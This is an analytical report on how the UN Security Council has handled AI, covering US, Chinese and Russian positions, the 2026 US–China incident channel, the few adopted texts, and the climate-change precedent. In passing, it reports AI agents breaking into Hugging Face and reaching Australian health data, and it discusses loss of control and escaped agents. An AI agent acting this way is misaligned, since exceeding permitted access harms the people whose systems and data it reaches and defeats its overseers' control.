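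In the Security Council's November 2026 debate, India said that AI tools and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises and respond more effectively, as Deccan Chronicle reports. The debate also covered how new tools could strengthen early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to allAfrica's *Security Council Live* (2026).

Speakers said less about mediation. Austria and Burundi thought AI could support it but gave few details. A mediator could use AI to translate proposals or compare drafts without much risk. Letting AI conduct the negotiations would be more dangerous, and Yi Zeng had opposed this in July 2023.

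The objections came largely from countries that have hosted or contributed peacekeepers. Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, said that AI could not resolve a conflict by itself because peace depends on trust, justice and political will. A warning of a massacre is only useful if governments respond, and the Council has sometimes failed to act on warnings. Rwanda, which sends many soldiers to UN missions, feared that AI could make peacekeeping less secure while rules and skills lag behind the technology.

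A system that monitors a ceasefire also collects data on the people who live there, and a warring party that obtained the data could use it to find its enemies. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, complained that outsiders too often control affected communities' data. Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for military and security technology. Liechtenstein suggested that affected communities should share ownership of humanitarian AI tools, and the Philippines wanted strong oversight of any AI that peacekeepers use.

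These are mostly arguments for using AI carefully, and few governments wanted missions to avoid it altogether. Translation and logistics are good places to start because a mistake is usually easy to correct. A list of suspected fighters would need much stricter checks.

### The same words with different meanings

Members agree most broadly that terrorists should not get dangerous AI, that the UN can use AI to help keep the peace, and that humans should remain in charge of weapons. Most governments also say that international law covers military AI. But several of the phrases they agree on are vague enough to suit countries that want different things.

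"Responsible use" is the most disputed phrase. South Korea and the Netherlands have built a series of summits around it. In September 2025, Russia complained that these summits left out most developing countries and divided AI into good and bad uses, and it asked who would decide which was which. Mexico, by contrast, said that talking about responsible use was not enough when nobody could be sure that the technology was predictable. It wanted substantive guarantees that armies would respect the law.

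Council members often use "misuse" to describe what an opponent does. Latvia described Ukraine's military AI as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and Russia's as part of an aggressor's arsenal. That distinction matters for deciding who started a war unlawfully, but the laws of war bind both sides equally, so an attack on civilians is illegal even in self-defence. The United States included "political control and social engineering" among the improper uses of AI, though a government accused of either would probably describe it as keeping public order.

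"Human control" has the widest support but may be the hardest phrase to turn into a rule. Russia endorsed it at France's meeting in September 2026 but said that each state should decide on its controls at national level, according to 尚 and 谭. Under that approach, one army could require an officer to approve every strike, another could require an officer only to switch the weapon on, and both could claim to have human control.

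## What do the United States, China and Russia want?

Russia is now closer to the United States than to China on who should control AI. Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls and the United States rejects new global structures, while China wants governments to agree on a global framework through the UN. This is unusual in the Council, where Russia and China often side against the United States. But the American and Russian governments have different reasons. American companies build most of the leading models, and their government wants to stay ahead. Russia has no company building models at that level and mostly wants to avoid rules that other countries write.

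### How American policy changed

When Antony Blinken chaired the Council's meeting in December 2024, the United States was among the most active promoters of AI work at the UN. In March of that year it had drafted the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI, which China co-sponsored and which passed without a vote. More than fifty countries had endorsed its declaration on military AI, and in November it had convened a network of government institutes that test advanced models. Blinken told the Council that AI could do enormous good but that its misuse could threaten peace and security. All these initiatives were voluntary, so the Biden administration was offering to lead without taking on binding obligations.

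Nine months later, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations press summary. He also said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called 'existential risks'" were dangers to progress. Yoshua Bengio had described such a risk earlier in the meeting.

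Kratsios returned on 23 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, for a meeting on loss of control. Borenstein and Peltz report that he said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures around it. He spoke about the risk more mildly than in 2025, when he had treated the fear itself as the problem. He now argued only that it did not justify either of these steps, but his conclusion about the UN was the same.

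He did accept that governments should talk. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which he applied to the Council and to other forums. So the United States will send a senior official to a meeting on AI, but it will resist any attempt to turn the discussion into rules. It took the same position in the General Assembly in February 2026, when it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

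### The American case against global governance

One can build a fairly strong case against a world AI regulator from Kratsios's short speeches. The regulator would have power over a technology that people increasingly use to learn, write and argue, and governments that censor their own citizens would help choose its staff and write its rules. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that overregulation encourages centralisation. If AI is as powerful as its critics fear, concentrating control over it in one institution is also dangerous.

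Limits that nobody can verify would also slow the United States down more than its rivals, because journalists, courts and shareholders can find out a good deal about what an American company is doing, while a company in a closed society can hide much more. Bengio had made a similar point about verification in 2025, but he concluded that governments should invest in it, whereas Kratsios concluded that they should not accept the limits.

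A national government can also act much faster than the UN. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes this to the US government rather than to any technical or business reason. No UN body could have taken the models offline then, or could do so now.

But the June episode also weakens the American case. Users in other countries lost access to the models because of a decision in Washington, and their governments had no vote in it. The United States was in effect governing AI globally by itself, and foreign governments may reasonably wonder why that is acceptable if joint governance by 193 countries is a threat to liberty.

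The American arguments are also much stronger against a world regulator than against smaller steps. A duty to warn other countries about a serious incident would not let anyone censor or hold back an American laboratory. The Trump administration seems to accept this, because it was making China a similar proposal in the same week.

### What stayed the same, and what Washington prefers

Both administrations wanted the United States to lead in AI, warned that governments could use AI to repress people, and talked to China directly. Neither asked the Council for binding rules. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

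The largest change is in the United States' view of the UN's purpose. The Biden administration used the General Assembly to spread principles it had largely drafted, which is an easy way for a powerful country to shape the behaviour of others. The Trump administration considers such texts the first step towards regulation and prefers to work with countries that already share its approach.

Its main project of this kind is Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supplies AI depends on, such as chips and critical minerals. At the group's second summit in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction.

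Helberg recommended "innovation sovereignty", which means being able to contribute to the next breakthroughs in partnership with other free-market economies. He contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", under which a country tries to build and control every part of its own technology, from the chips upwards. His advice makes economic sense for most countries, since few could ever make their own advanced chips. It also suits the United States, because a country that gives up on building its own systems will probably buy American ones. Kratsios made a friendlier version of this offer to the Council in September 2026, saying that the United States wanted its allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology".

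The administration does see some use for the UN. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. He did not offer to let outsiders check on AI companies.

### What China asks for

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave the Council his government's fullest recent account of its position at the French meeting in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he began with trade, saying that AI is part of global supply chains and that every country has the right to choose its AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, probably meaning groups such as Pax Silica.

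Fu's best argument against these groups was that if rival blocs develop separate technical standards and incompatible systems, they create a hidden security danger for everyone. He has a point, because two countries that test their models in different ways will find it hard to compare results or understand each other's warnings.

He also called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted developing countries to have more representation in decisions about AI, and he encouraged open-source software. China has pressed this theme for some time. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, with American support, a resolution China had sponsored on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. China also leads a group of friendly countries on the same subject. Speaking to that group, Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative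 to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, linked AI governance to the UN's 2030 development goals.

Many developing countries share these concerns, as Somalia and Algeria showed in their 2025 speeches. The concerns also fit China's interests closely. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese companies make many of the best models that anyone can download. Fewer barriers and more open software would therefore help China to catch up and find customers. This does not make the arguments wrong, but the world Fu described would benefit China, much as the world Helberg described would benefit the United States.

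Fu also distinguished risks that arise within AI systems from those that follow from their use. Loss of control presumably belongs to the first kind. He wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation for both kinds, and Sam Altman and Bengio made similar requests at the same meeting. Fu did not say what an emergency response would consist of, or whether openness or control should come first when the two conflict.

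### How much human control does China want?

Fu asked states to be cautious with military AI and to avoid miscalculation and arms races. He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, and he said humans must always make the final decision.

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told an informal UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). On this view, governments can influence how armed forces use AI but cannot get them to give it up.

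China has also very narrowly defined the weapons it objects to. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, it listed five basic characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of the circumstances, and it can learn to do things people did not expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. A ban using this definition would leave nearly every real system lawful, including drones that choose their own targets but that an operator can still switch off.

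### Does support for the UN mean support for the Council?

China's leaders have fairly consistently wanted international rules of some kind. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that countries urgently needed to reach a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). A year later Fu wanted a widely accepted global framework soon. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China, unlike the United States, as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

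Fu calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, but he does not say that the Security Council should do the governing, and several of his other positions count against giving it that role. He wants developing countries to have a greater say, and they have much more say in the General Assembly, where each has a vote, than in the Council, where five countries have a veto. China took its own resolution on AI to the Assembly and has never proposed a draft on AI in the Council.

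Fu gave another reason for doubt at Latvia's debate on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he said governments should "avoid overstretching the concept of national security" and protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes. He was presumably talking about American export controls, which the United States justifies on security grounds. A Council decision that treated AI as a security threat could restrict trade in a similar way, so China might oppose it unless it targeted only terrorists and criminals, whose misuse of AI Fu wanted governments to fight.

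He also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs. On a strict view, inspecting a country's most advanced laboratories counts as interference. So China's support for oversight "within a UN framework" could turn out to mean a forum for exchanging information, with no right to inspect Chinese companies.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Fu told the Council in September 2026 that it now existed in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. He welcomed more members. Open membership distinguishes it from the "small circles" he criticised, but it is separate from the UN and based in China, so it could compete with the UN channel that he wants to be the main one. It could also become useful to the UN if enough countries join and it produces technical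 standards that others adopt. The United States is unlikely to join, given its stated aim of countering Chinese influence in bodies that set rules for AI.

### What Russia objects to

Russia had the most doubts about the first AI meeting in 2023, and at South Korea's debate in 2025 it still questioned whether AI in general was the Council's business. By September 2026 its position was more constructive. According to 尚 and 谭, its deputy ambassador told the French meeting that Russia wanted human control on terms that each state sets for itself, and inclusive international dialogue between governments, conducted by consensus.

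There is a serious argument for each part of this. The Council has fifteen members, and the other 178 UN members would have no vote on rules it imposed on them. States are also more likely to keep rules they agreed to. If dialogue takes place between governments, companies cannot negotiate rules for themselves. Three of the four guests at the French meeting ran American AI companies, and a government under American sanctions could hardly regard them as neutral experts.

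Consensus also protects Russia's interests. The General Assembly decides by vote, so Russia can lose there, as it did in December 2024, when only it and North Korea voted against a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any single government, including Russia, can block a treaty there. Russia calls those talks the best forum for the subject and has opposed a new treaty on it, arguing that the existing laws of war are enough.

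Russia objects to the Council treating a whole technology as a threat, but it evidently accepts that science and technology can fall within the Council's mandate when it is accusing another state. In 2022 it asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate its claims about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour. Even on the Russian view, the Council could probably consider a cyber attack that used AI and that investigators had traced to a particular government, although Russia would veto any action if the government were its own.

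In 2025 Russia itself linked AI to conflict. According to the United Nations summary, its representative said that the AI industry could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that AI could also take over nearly 40% of jobs. Rich countries would gain most, and the widening gap could lead to social tensions and new conflicts. AI might plausibly cause wars this way over the long term, but the Council has few ways to deal with unemployment, so the argument also supports Russia's view that other bodies should handle the subject.

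The weakness in Russia's position is that national controls protect only the country that has them. An AI agent running in a badly supervised data centre can reach computers in a well-supervised country almost at once. If each state chooses its own level of safety, a careful state's safety will depend on the most careless state, and dialogue by consensus gives the careful state no way to insist on higher standards.

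### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 26 September 2026, three days after the French meeting, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi had just finished a three-day summit in Washington. The United States proposed the channel, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed it beforehand. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) describes the proposal as a notification mechanism that would cover significant incidents and increase transparency.

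The published terms are brief. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which contains two commitments:

- The two countries "established" a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026.
- They "agreed to establish" a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

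Trump wants American documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The term does not refer here to machines far beyond human ability. The White House announced that China had agreed to the new name for the dialogue, but Fu still spoke of AI at the Council in November.

The different verbs matter because in September the dialogue already existed, at least on paper, while the governments still had to create the channel. The passage IANS quotes leaves out what counts as an incident, whether either side must report one to the other, and how quickly. Bessent had said that officials would discuss the communication protocols at their next meeting in Shenzhen, so these details were probably still undecided.

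A notification mechanism, which the United States first proposed, would normally involve a duty to report, whereas a communication channel can be just a telephone line. The two governments had not announced such a duty, though they may yet agree on one. China's account of the summit was a single page, which Wu (2026) calls light on details in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty, so either government could abandon it without breaking international law.

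The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Such communication is only useful if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

A better precedent is the Cold War agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement defined which incidents required a warning, and the two countries already had a hotline for sending it. An AI agreement could follow the same model, but it would be harder to draft because a break-in by an AI agent is less obvious than a possible nuclear detonation and may look like ordinary hacking for days or weeks.

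The mood at the summit suggested that neither leader wanted much more. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts the two men, and their tone certainly differed. But Xi's statement committed him to nothing specific, and Washington's actions on AI safety were somewhat more cautious than Trump's words; his own treasury secretary had proposed the notification mechanism.

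### Why they made the deal outside the Council

The United States and China did not need the Council to set up a warning system between them. Nearly all the companies that build frontier models are based in the two countries, so such a system would cover the most likely sources of a serious incident. They could agree on it without nine votes, Russia's consent or a verbatim record of what each side admitted. A bilateral system also raises none of the Trump administration's fears about global governance, which Kratsios had described days earlier.

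A summit also lets governments exchange concessions across issues, which they cannot do at a Council meeting where AI is the only subject. According to Wu, AI was one item in a package that included a two-month extension of the trade truce, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and Chinese purchases of American coal. A government that gets something it wants on trade may accept something it cares less about on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because the groups could stop disputes from escalating.

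The arrangement fits China's principles less well. Fu had told the Council that AI should not be a game for rich countries, and three days later his government made a private agreement with the United States. No developing country took part. Australia, whose health data an OpenAI agent had reached in June, would have no right to a warning through the channel. For now, the channel protects only the two countries that already know most about what their companies are doing. If the two governments learn to exchange warnings reliably, they could later open it to others, perhaps through the UN.

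### The three positions compared

The table covers statements from December 2024 onwards, except where it gives an earlier date.

| Question | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Council a proper forum? | For discussion, as long as it does not lead to global governance | For discussion and for a response to misuse by terrorists and criminals; the UN as a whole should be the main channel | Doubtful for AI in general; prefers specialised forums that work by consensus |
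| Does it want binding international rules? | No | Wants a global framework with broad support; no statement found on whether it should bind states | Wants national controls and opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Who should verify that others keep to the rules? | No statement found on checking AI systems; offered AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons | No statement found | No statement found; opposed supranational oversight in 2023 |
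| Is slowing development acceptable? | Not as an international policy, although the government's own action took two models offline in June 2026 | No statement found; in 2023 it wanted people to be able to pause AI at critical moments | No statement found |

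## What has the Council adopted on AI, and why so little?

The Council is not known to have adopted a resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) counted only one adopted text on technology as a subject in its own right, an October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments. Reports of the French briefing in September 2026 and the Latvian debate in November mention no text from either meeting.

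No draft on AI has become public, but a member may have tried one privately. Members first show drafts to each other in private, and a draft that fails at this stage leaves no official trace. In 2021, Estonia wrote a draft presidential statement on cyber security, consulted the other members one by one and gave up.

The closest thing to an adopted text is a joint statement by four members. Slovenia issued it with Denmark, France and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's term, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. They promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate, which is diplomatic language for continuing to pay attention. Although they needed nobody else's consent, they took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes their caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council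 should have any role in governing it. Britain and South Korea, which had each convened a meeting on AI, did not join the statement.

### Texts on other subjects

The Council has written about technology much more often when its subject was terrorism. These are the main counter-terrorism texts, along with one on peacekeeping and the statement on science.

| Text | What it covers on technology | What it asks for |
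|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Terrorists' use of communication technologies | States should exchange information about it faster |
| Resolution 2129 (2013) | Use of the internet to incite, recruit, raise money and plan attacks | Notes the problem |
| Resolution 2178 (2014) | Terrorists' exploitation of technology | States should cooperate to prevent it |
| Resolution 2341 (2017) | Attacks on critical infrastructure, including cyber attacks | States should prepare better; a committee should look for gaps |
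| Resolution 2396 (2017) | Biometric data for identifying terrorists | States must collect it, and should work with technology companies on digital evidence |
| Presidential statement, August 2021 | Technology in peacekeeping | Missions should make better use of it |
| Presidential statement, December 2022 | Terrorists' use of new technologies | A committee should consider voluntary principles |
| Presidential statement, October 2024 | Scientific developments | The Council should take them into account |
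| Presidential statement, September 2026 | Terrorists' use of the internet, drones and other technologies | States should cooperate against it |

Most of these passages are recommendations, even in resolutions that also contain binding paragraphs. Resolution 2396 has the strongest requirement and comes closest to regulating AI. It requires every state to set up systems to collect biometric data and gives facial recognition as one example, so it encourages governments to use AI.

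### The statement of October 2024

Switzerland, then an elected member, held the presidency in October 2024 and convened a briefing on how scientific developments would affect peace and security. The briefing's main example was neurotechnology, which connects devices to the brain or nerves, but speakers also discussed AI. According to the United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024), Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, mentioned artificial general intelligence and listed loss of control among the threats that governments could prevent by understanding new technology early. China's representative blamed "AI-driven algorithms" for destruction and civilian casualties in Gaza and Lebanon.

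The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), adopted that afternoon, has ten paragraphs and does not mention AI. The closest reference is a sentence in which the Council recognises that several scientific fields are converging and may bring an "unprecedented acceleration in capabilities" this decade. The only promise is at the end, where the Council declares a "continued commitment" to considering scientific advances "more systematically".

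This commitment applies only to the Council, and only where science affects peace and security and the matter falls within the Council's mandate. The Council set no deadline, requested no report and put nobody in charge, so it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise. The word "continued" also implies that the Council was already doing what it promised.

Security Council Report's *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024) describes Switzerland's first draft, introduced on 4 October, which went further than the text the Council adopted. The draft invited the Secretary-General to brief the Council on scientific advances every year and to consider them when analysing conflicts and planning missions. It also suggested that he cover them in his reports on particular countries. The whole paragraph was removed after one member objected.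 References to the laws of war, human rights law and the ethical use of science were also removed, and an acknowledgement of the General Assembly's work was added, each at the request of one member.

Diplomats settled the wording under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. Members broke the silence three times in seventeen days. Security Council Report does not name them or say whether the same member objected more than once. At the meeting, Russia argued that the Council "should not encroach" on the work of the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee, so it may have been the member that objected to the passage on missions, but other members may have shared that view.

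The annual briefing proposed in the lost paragraph would have given the Secretary-General a regular occasion to raise AI, without waiting for a member to devote part of its presidency to it. Slovenia's president was still asking for regular briefings eleven months later.

### The statement of September 2026

The Council adopted a presidential statement at its counter-terrorism briefing on 11 September 2026, under France's presidency. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, but recognised that innovation could also help governments fight terrorism. It was more specific about drones, which it said terrorists were using to attack critical infrastructure and public places and to traffic drugs and arms.

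The main request, in Xinhua's words, was that states "act cooperatively to prevent and counter" the use of these technologies for terrorist purposes. This sets a goal but leaves governments to decide how to meet it. The Council had urged something similar in resolution 2178 twelve years earlier.

It is unclear whether the Council named AI. Xinhua's account does not mention it. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* (2026) quotes a "press statement", adopted unanimously the same day, according to which the Council must "establish an effective system" against terrorists' use of drones, satellites, social media and AI. The Council may have issued a second text, or the reporter may have quoted a summary of the meeting. An "effective system" would be a much larger undertaking than anything in Xinhua's account, but a press statement would not be a Council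 decision.

Global Issues reported that the talks on the presidential statement were tense, partly over "new tech language" and references to particular groups. It did not say who objected or to which words, so the episode is poor evidence for any theory about the permanent members. It also wrongly called the statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years. The Council had adopted one in December 2022, and the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025) describes another from January 2025.

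Twelve days later, the same fifteen members met under the same president to discuss loss of control over AI and adopted nothing. Terrorism was an easier subject because the Council already had a committee, sanctions lists and 25 years of agreed wording to reuse, and because no member was willing to defend terrorists.

### The permanent members' disagreements

The usual explanation for the lack of an AI text is that the Council's five permanent members disagree. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* concludes that they lack the consensus needed for a new agenda item or a dedicated body on AI.

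That probably explains why the Council has not set up anything permanent, but a short statement needs much less agreement. All five permanent members accepted a statement on science in 2024 and another on terrorists' use of technology in 2026. The United States and China also supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, so they had wording they could both accept when Blinken chaired the Council's AI meeting that December. American hostility to UN work on AI came later, so it cannot explain why the 2023 and 2024 meetings ended without a text.

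No permanent member is known to have vetoed or openly blocked a draft on AI in the way Russia blocked a resolution on climate change, which would be the best evidence for this explanation. The permanent members may also not be the only obstacle, since any of the fifteen members can stop a presidential statement. When Estonia consulted members about its cyber draft, it found general support for the aims but persistent divisions over how international law applies and over interfering with talks in the General Assembly. Security Council Report does not say that the doubters were all permanent members.

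### Meetings designed without a text

A simpler explanation is that conveners did not try to get a text adopted. Britain and South Korea each circulated a concept note with no draft attached. From 2016 to 2025, Council members held 23 meetings specifically on technology, and nearly two-thirds of them were Arria-formula meetings, at which members cannot adopt anything.

The outcomes of the formal meetings depended on more than their format. Switzerland's briefing produced a statement, although it was held under the same broad agenda item as Britain's meeting. Switzerland had prepared for months, with an Arria-formula meeting in May, sessions for visiting Council members in Geneva in August and a draft at the start of October. An elected member usually holds the presidency only once or twice in its term, and must choose whether to devote its diplomats' time to securing prominent speakers or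 negotiating a text. South Korea was bringing its president to New York to chair its debate, and failing to agree on a text would have been embarrassing.

But conveners may avoid drafting a text because they expect objections, in which case members' disagreements partly explain the choice of format. Records of conveners' private consultations would help separate the two explanations, but governments seldom publish them. For now, the Swiss case suggests that a determined convener could have obtained at least a weak statement on AI before American policy changed in 2025.

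### The pull of the General Assembly

Many states would rather settle rules in the General Assembly, where all of them have a vote. At the Council's cyber debate in June 2024, Egypt said the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" on matters that need an inclusive process. Brazil has warned that another forum in the Council would divert scarce resources and make agreement in the Assembly harder. The Assembly's work on AI has also advanced while the Council has held debates. In the summer of 2026, the UN convened all 193 members in Geneva for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

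This is a good explanation for why nobody has asked the Council to write general rules for AI companies. It is less convincing for a text about peacekeeping, sanctions or a particular incident, since the Assembly is not a substitute for the Council there. Brazil itself accepts that the Council may have to respond to "specific cyber incidents" that affect peace and security. Drafters can also meet the concern by acknowledging the Assembly's work in a sentence, as they did in the October 2024 statement.

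Some of the disagreement is about AI itself and would arise in any forum. States have often found it easier to agree on AI outside the Council, but not always. When all UN members negotiated the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration that world leaders adopted in September 2024, they dropped a separate action on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, but kept a commitment to continue assessing the risks of military AI.

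### What would a text be for?

Members might also hesitate because they do not know what a Council text on AI would achieve. It is not obvious, for example, what a resolution about an escaped AI agent would order. Requests at the 2025 debate ranged from practical guides for peacekeepers to red lines for developers, and a text covering all of this would have had little focus. The Center on International Cooperation adds that the Council was designed to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, while AI-enabled conflict often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe.

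One member had an annual briefing by the Secretary-General removed from the Swiss draft. Everyone could understand that proposal, so uncertainty cannot explain its removal. The vague promise to consider science "more systematically" survived, which suggests that some governments are more comfortable with a text when its effect is unclear. A draft with one narrow instruction, such as asking UN missions to report attacks on them that use AI, would better test whether uncertainty is holding members back. If they rejected that too, they could not easily blame confusion about its purpose.

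The conveners' choices are the best of the four explanations for why the Council adopted no text on AI in 2023 and 2024. Objections by individual members better explain why the texts that do exist are weak. Since 2025, American policy has made even a modest statement harder to obtain, because consensus requires the agreement of the United States, which now sees such texts as a step towards regulation.

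### What meetings have changed without a text

Defenders can reply that adopted texts are a poor measure of the debates' value, because diplomats learn about a subject, find out who agrees with them and return to it later. France and Greece, two of the four countries behind the joint statement of December 2025, both held meetings on technology during their presidencies the following autumn.

The informal expert group on technology, peace and security is the best example of a practical result. In March 2026, after reviewing a decade of the Council's meetings on technology, Security Council Report recommended that members set up a group with almost the same name. The group first met eight months later. The debates may not have caused this, but they gave supporters a record of interest to point to. The Council had not adopted a presidential statement or resolution devoted to AI before the group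 was set up.

UN peacekeepers have also started building AI tools without a Council text on AI. The mission in Cyprus is developing an AI agent that searches its historical data, and the mission in the Central African Republic is developing another to help with analysis. Many Council members had encouraged such uses since 2023, but the UN's shortage of money and its existing plans for digital tools are at least as likely to be why the missions are building them.

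The US–China channel for AI incidents was announced three days after the French meeting, but there is no sign that anything said in the Council led to it.

The Council can use a text to give an existing body a task, which it cannot do through discussion alone. In the December 2022 statement, described in ThePrint's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement*, the Council asked its Counter-Terrorism Committee to consider voluntary principles on terrorists' use of new technologies. A year later the committee adopted a set of principles on drones. The Council was able to assign this work even though the statement was no more binding than the one on science.

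## What happened when climate, disease and cyber attacks came to the Council?

Long before Britain convened the first AI meeting in 2023, governments had asked the Security Council to deal with threats the Charter's drafters did not have in mind. The Council adopted resolutions on HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19, and called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security. It has issued only one weak statement on climate change, and no resolution or presidential statement devoted to cyber attacks. Most objections to a Council role on AI predate the AI debates, and in some cases the same diplomats had made them before.

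### Climate change: fourteen years from debate to veto

Britain also brought climate change to the Council. On 17 April 2007 its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired a day-long debate with more than 50 speakers (United Nations, *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change*, 2007). She expected flooding, disease and famine to cause migration on an unprecedented scale, and drought to intensify competition for food and water. She assured other UN bodies that the Council was not trying to take over their work.

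China's representative answered that the Council had neither the expertise nor the broad membership to handle climate change. Pakistan, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77, complained that the Council kept encroaching on the General Assembly. Papua New Guinea replied for the Pacific islands that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. It wanted the Council to keep the subject under continuous review, not to negotiate emissions cuts. Singapore thought the Council should have "some sort of a role" without taking the lead, and its foreign minister said something similar about AI eighteen years later.

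The Council's only text devoted to climate change, a presidential statement, followed on 20 July 2011. In it, members expressed concern that "possible adverse effects" of climate change might, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats to peace. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, was much blunter that day, saying climate change "is a threat to international peace and security", according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011).

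Germany tried for a resolution in 2020 but gave up when the first Trump administration told it that the United States would block any general text on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). After Joe Biden became president, Ireland and Niger circulated a more modest draft. According to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021), the draft called for the Secretary-General to report within two years on how climate change affected security in places already on the Council's agenda, and to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict prevention. It also encouraged peacekeeping missions to bring in climate specialists, but did not require any country to cut its emissions.

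Twelve of the fifteen members supported it. China, India and Russia sent the others nearly identical letters of objection, arguing that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns". Crisis Group reports that France urged Ireland to avoid a showdown because it feared a veto would set the subject back, while the United States seems to have preferred a tougher line towards Russia.

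On 13 December 2021, twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed, although 113 countries had co-sponsored it.

### What the three opponents argued

The official record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021) contains a better case against the draft than its supporters tended to admit. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, worried most about where a general link between climate and security would lead. He argued that because every country feels the effects of climate change, anyone who wanted an unfriendly government on the Council's agenda could easily find a pretext. He called this a "ticking time bomb". Two weeks earlier his deputy, Dmitry Polyanskiy, who later made Russia's case against Britain's AI meeting, had warned that using Chapter VII on climate "might be very dangerous".

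Nebenzia also said that climate was a convenient excuse for ignoring the real causes of wars, and that peacekeepers could not learn to assess its effects in a short training course because real research required experts, equipment and time. He cited the 80 countries that had not co-sponsored the draft as evidence that the world was divided, but those countries did not necessarily oppose it. Kenya, for example, voted for it.

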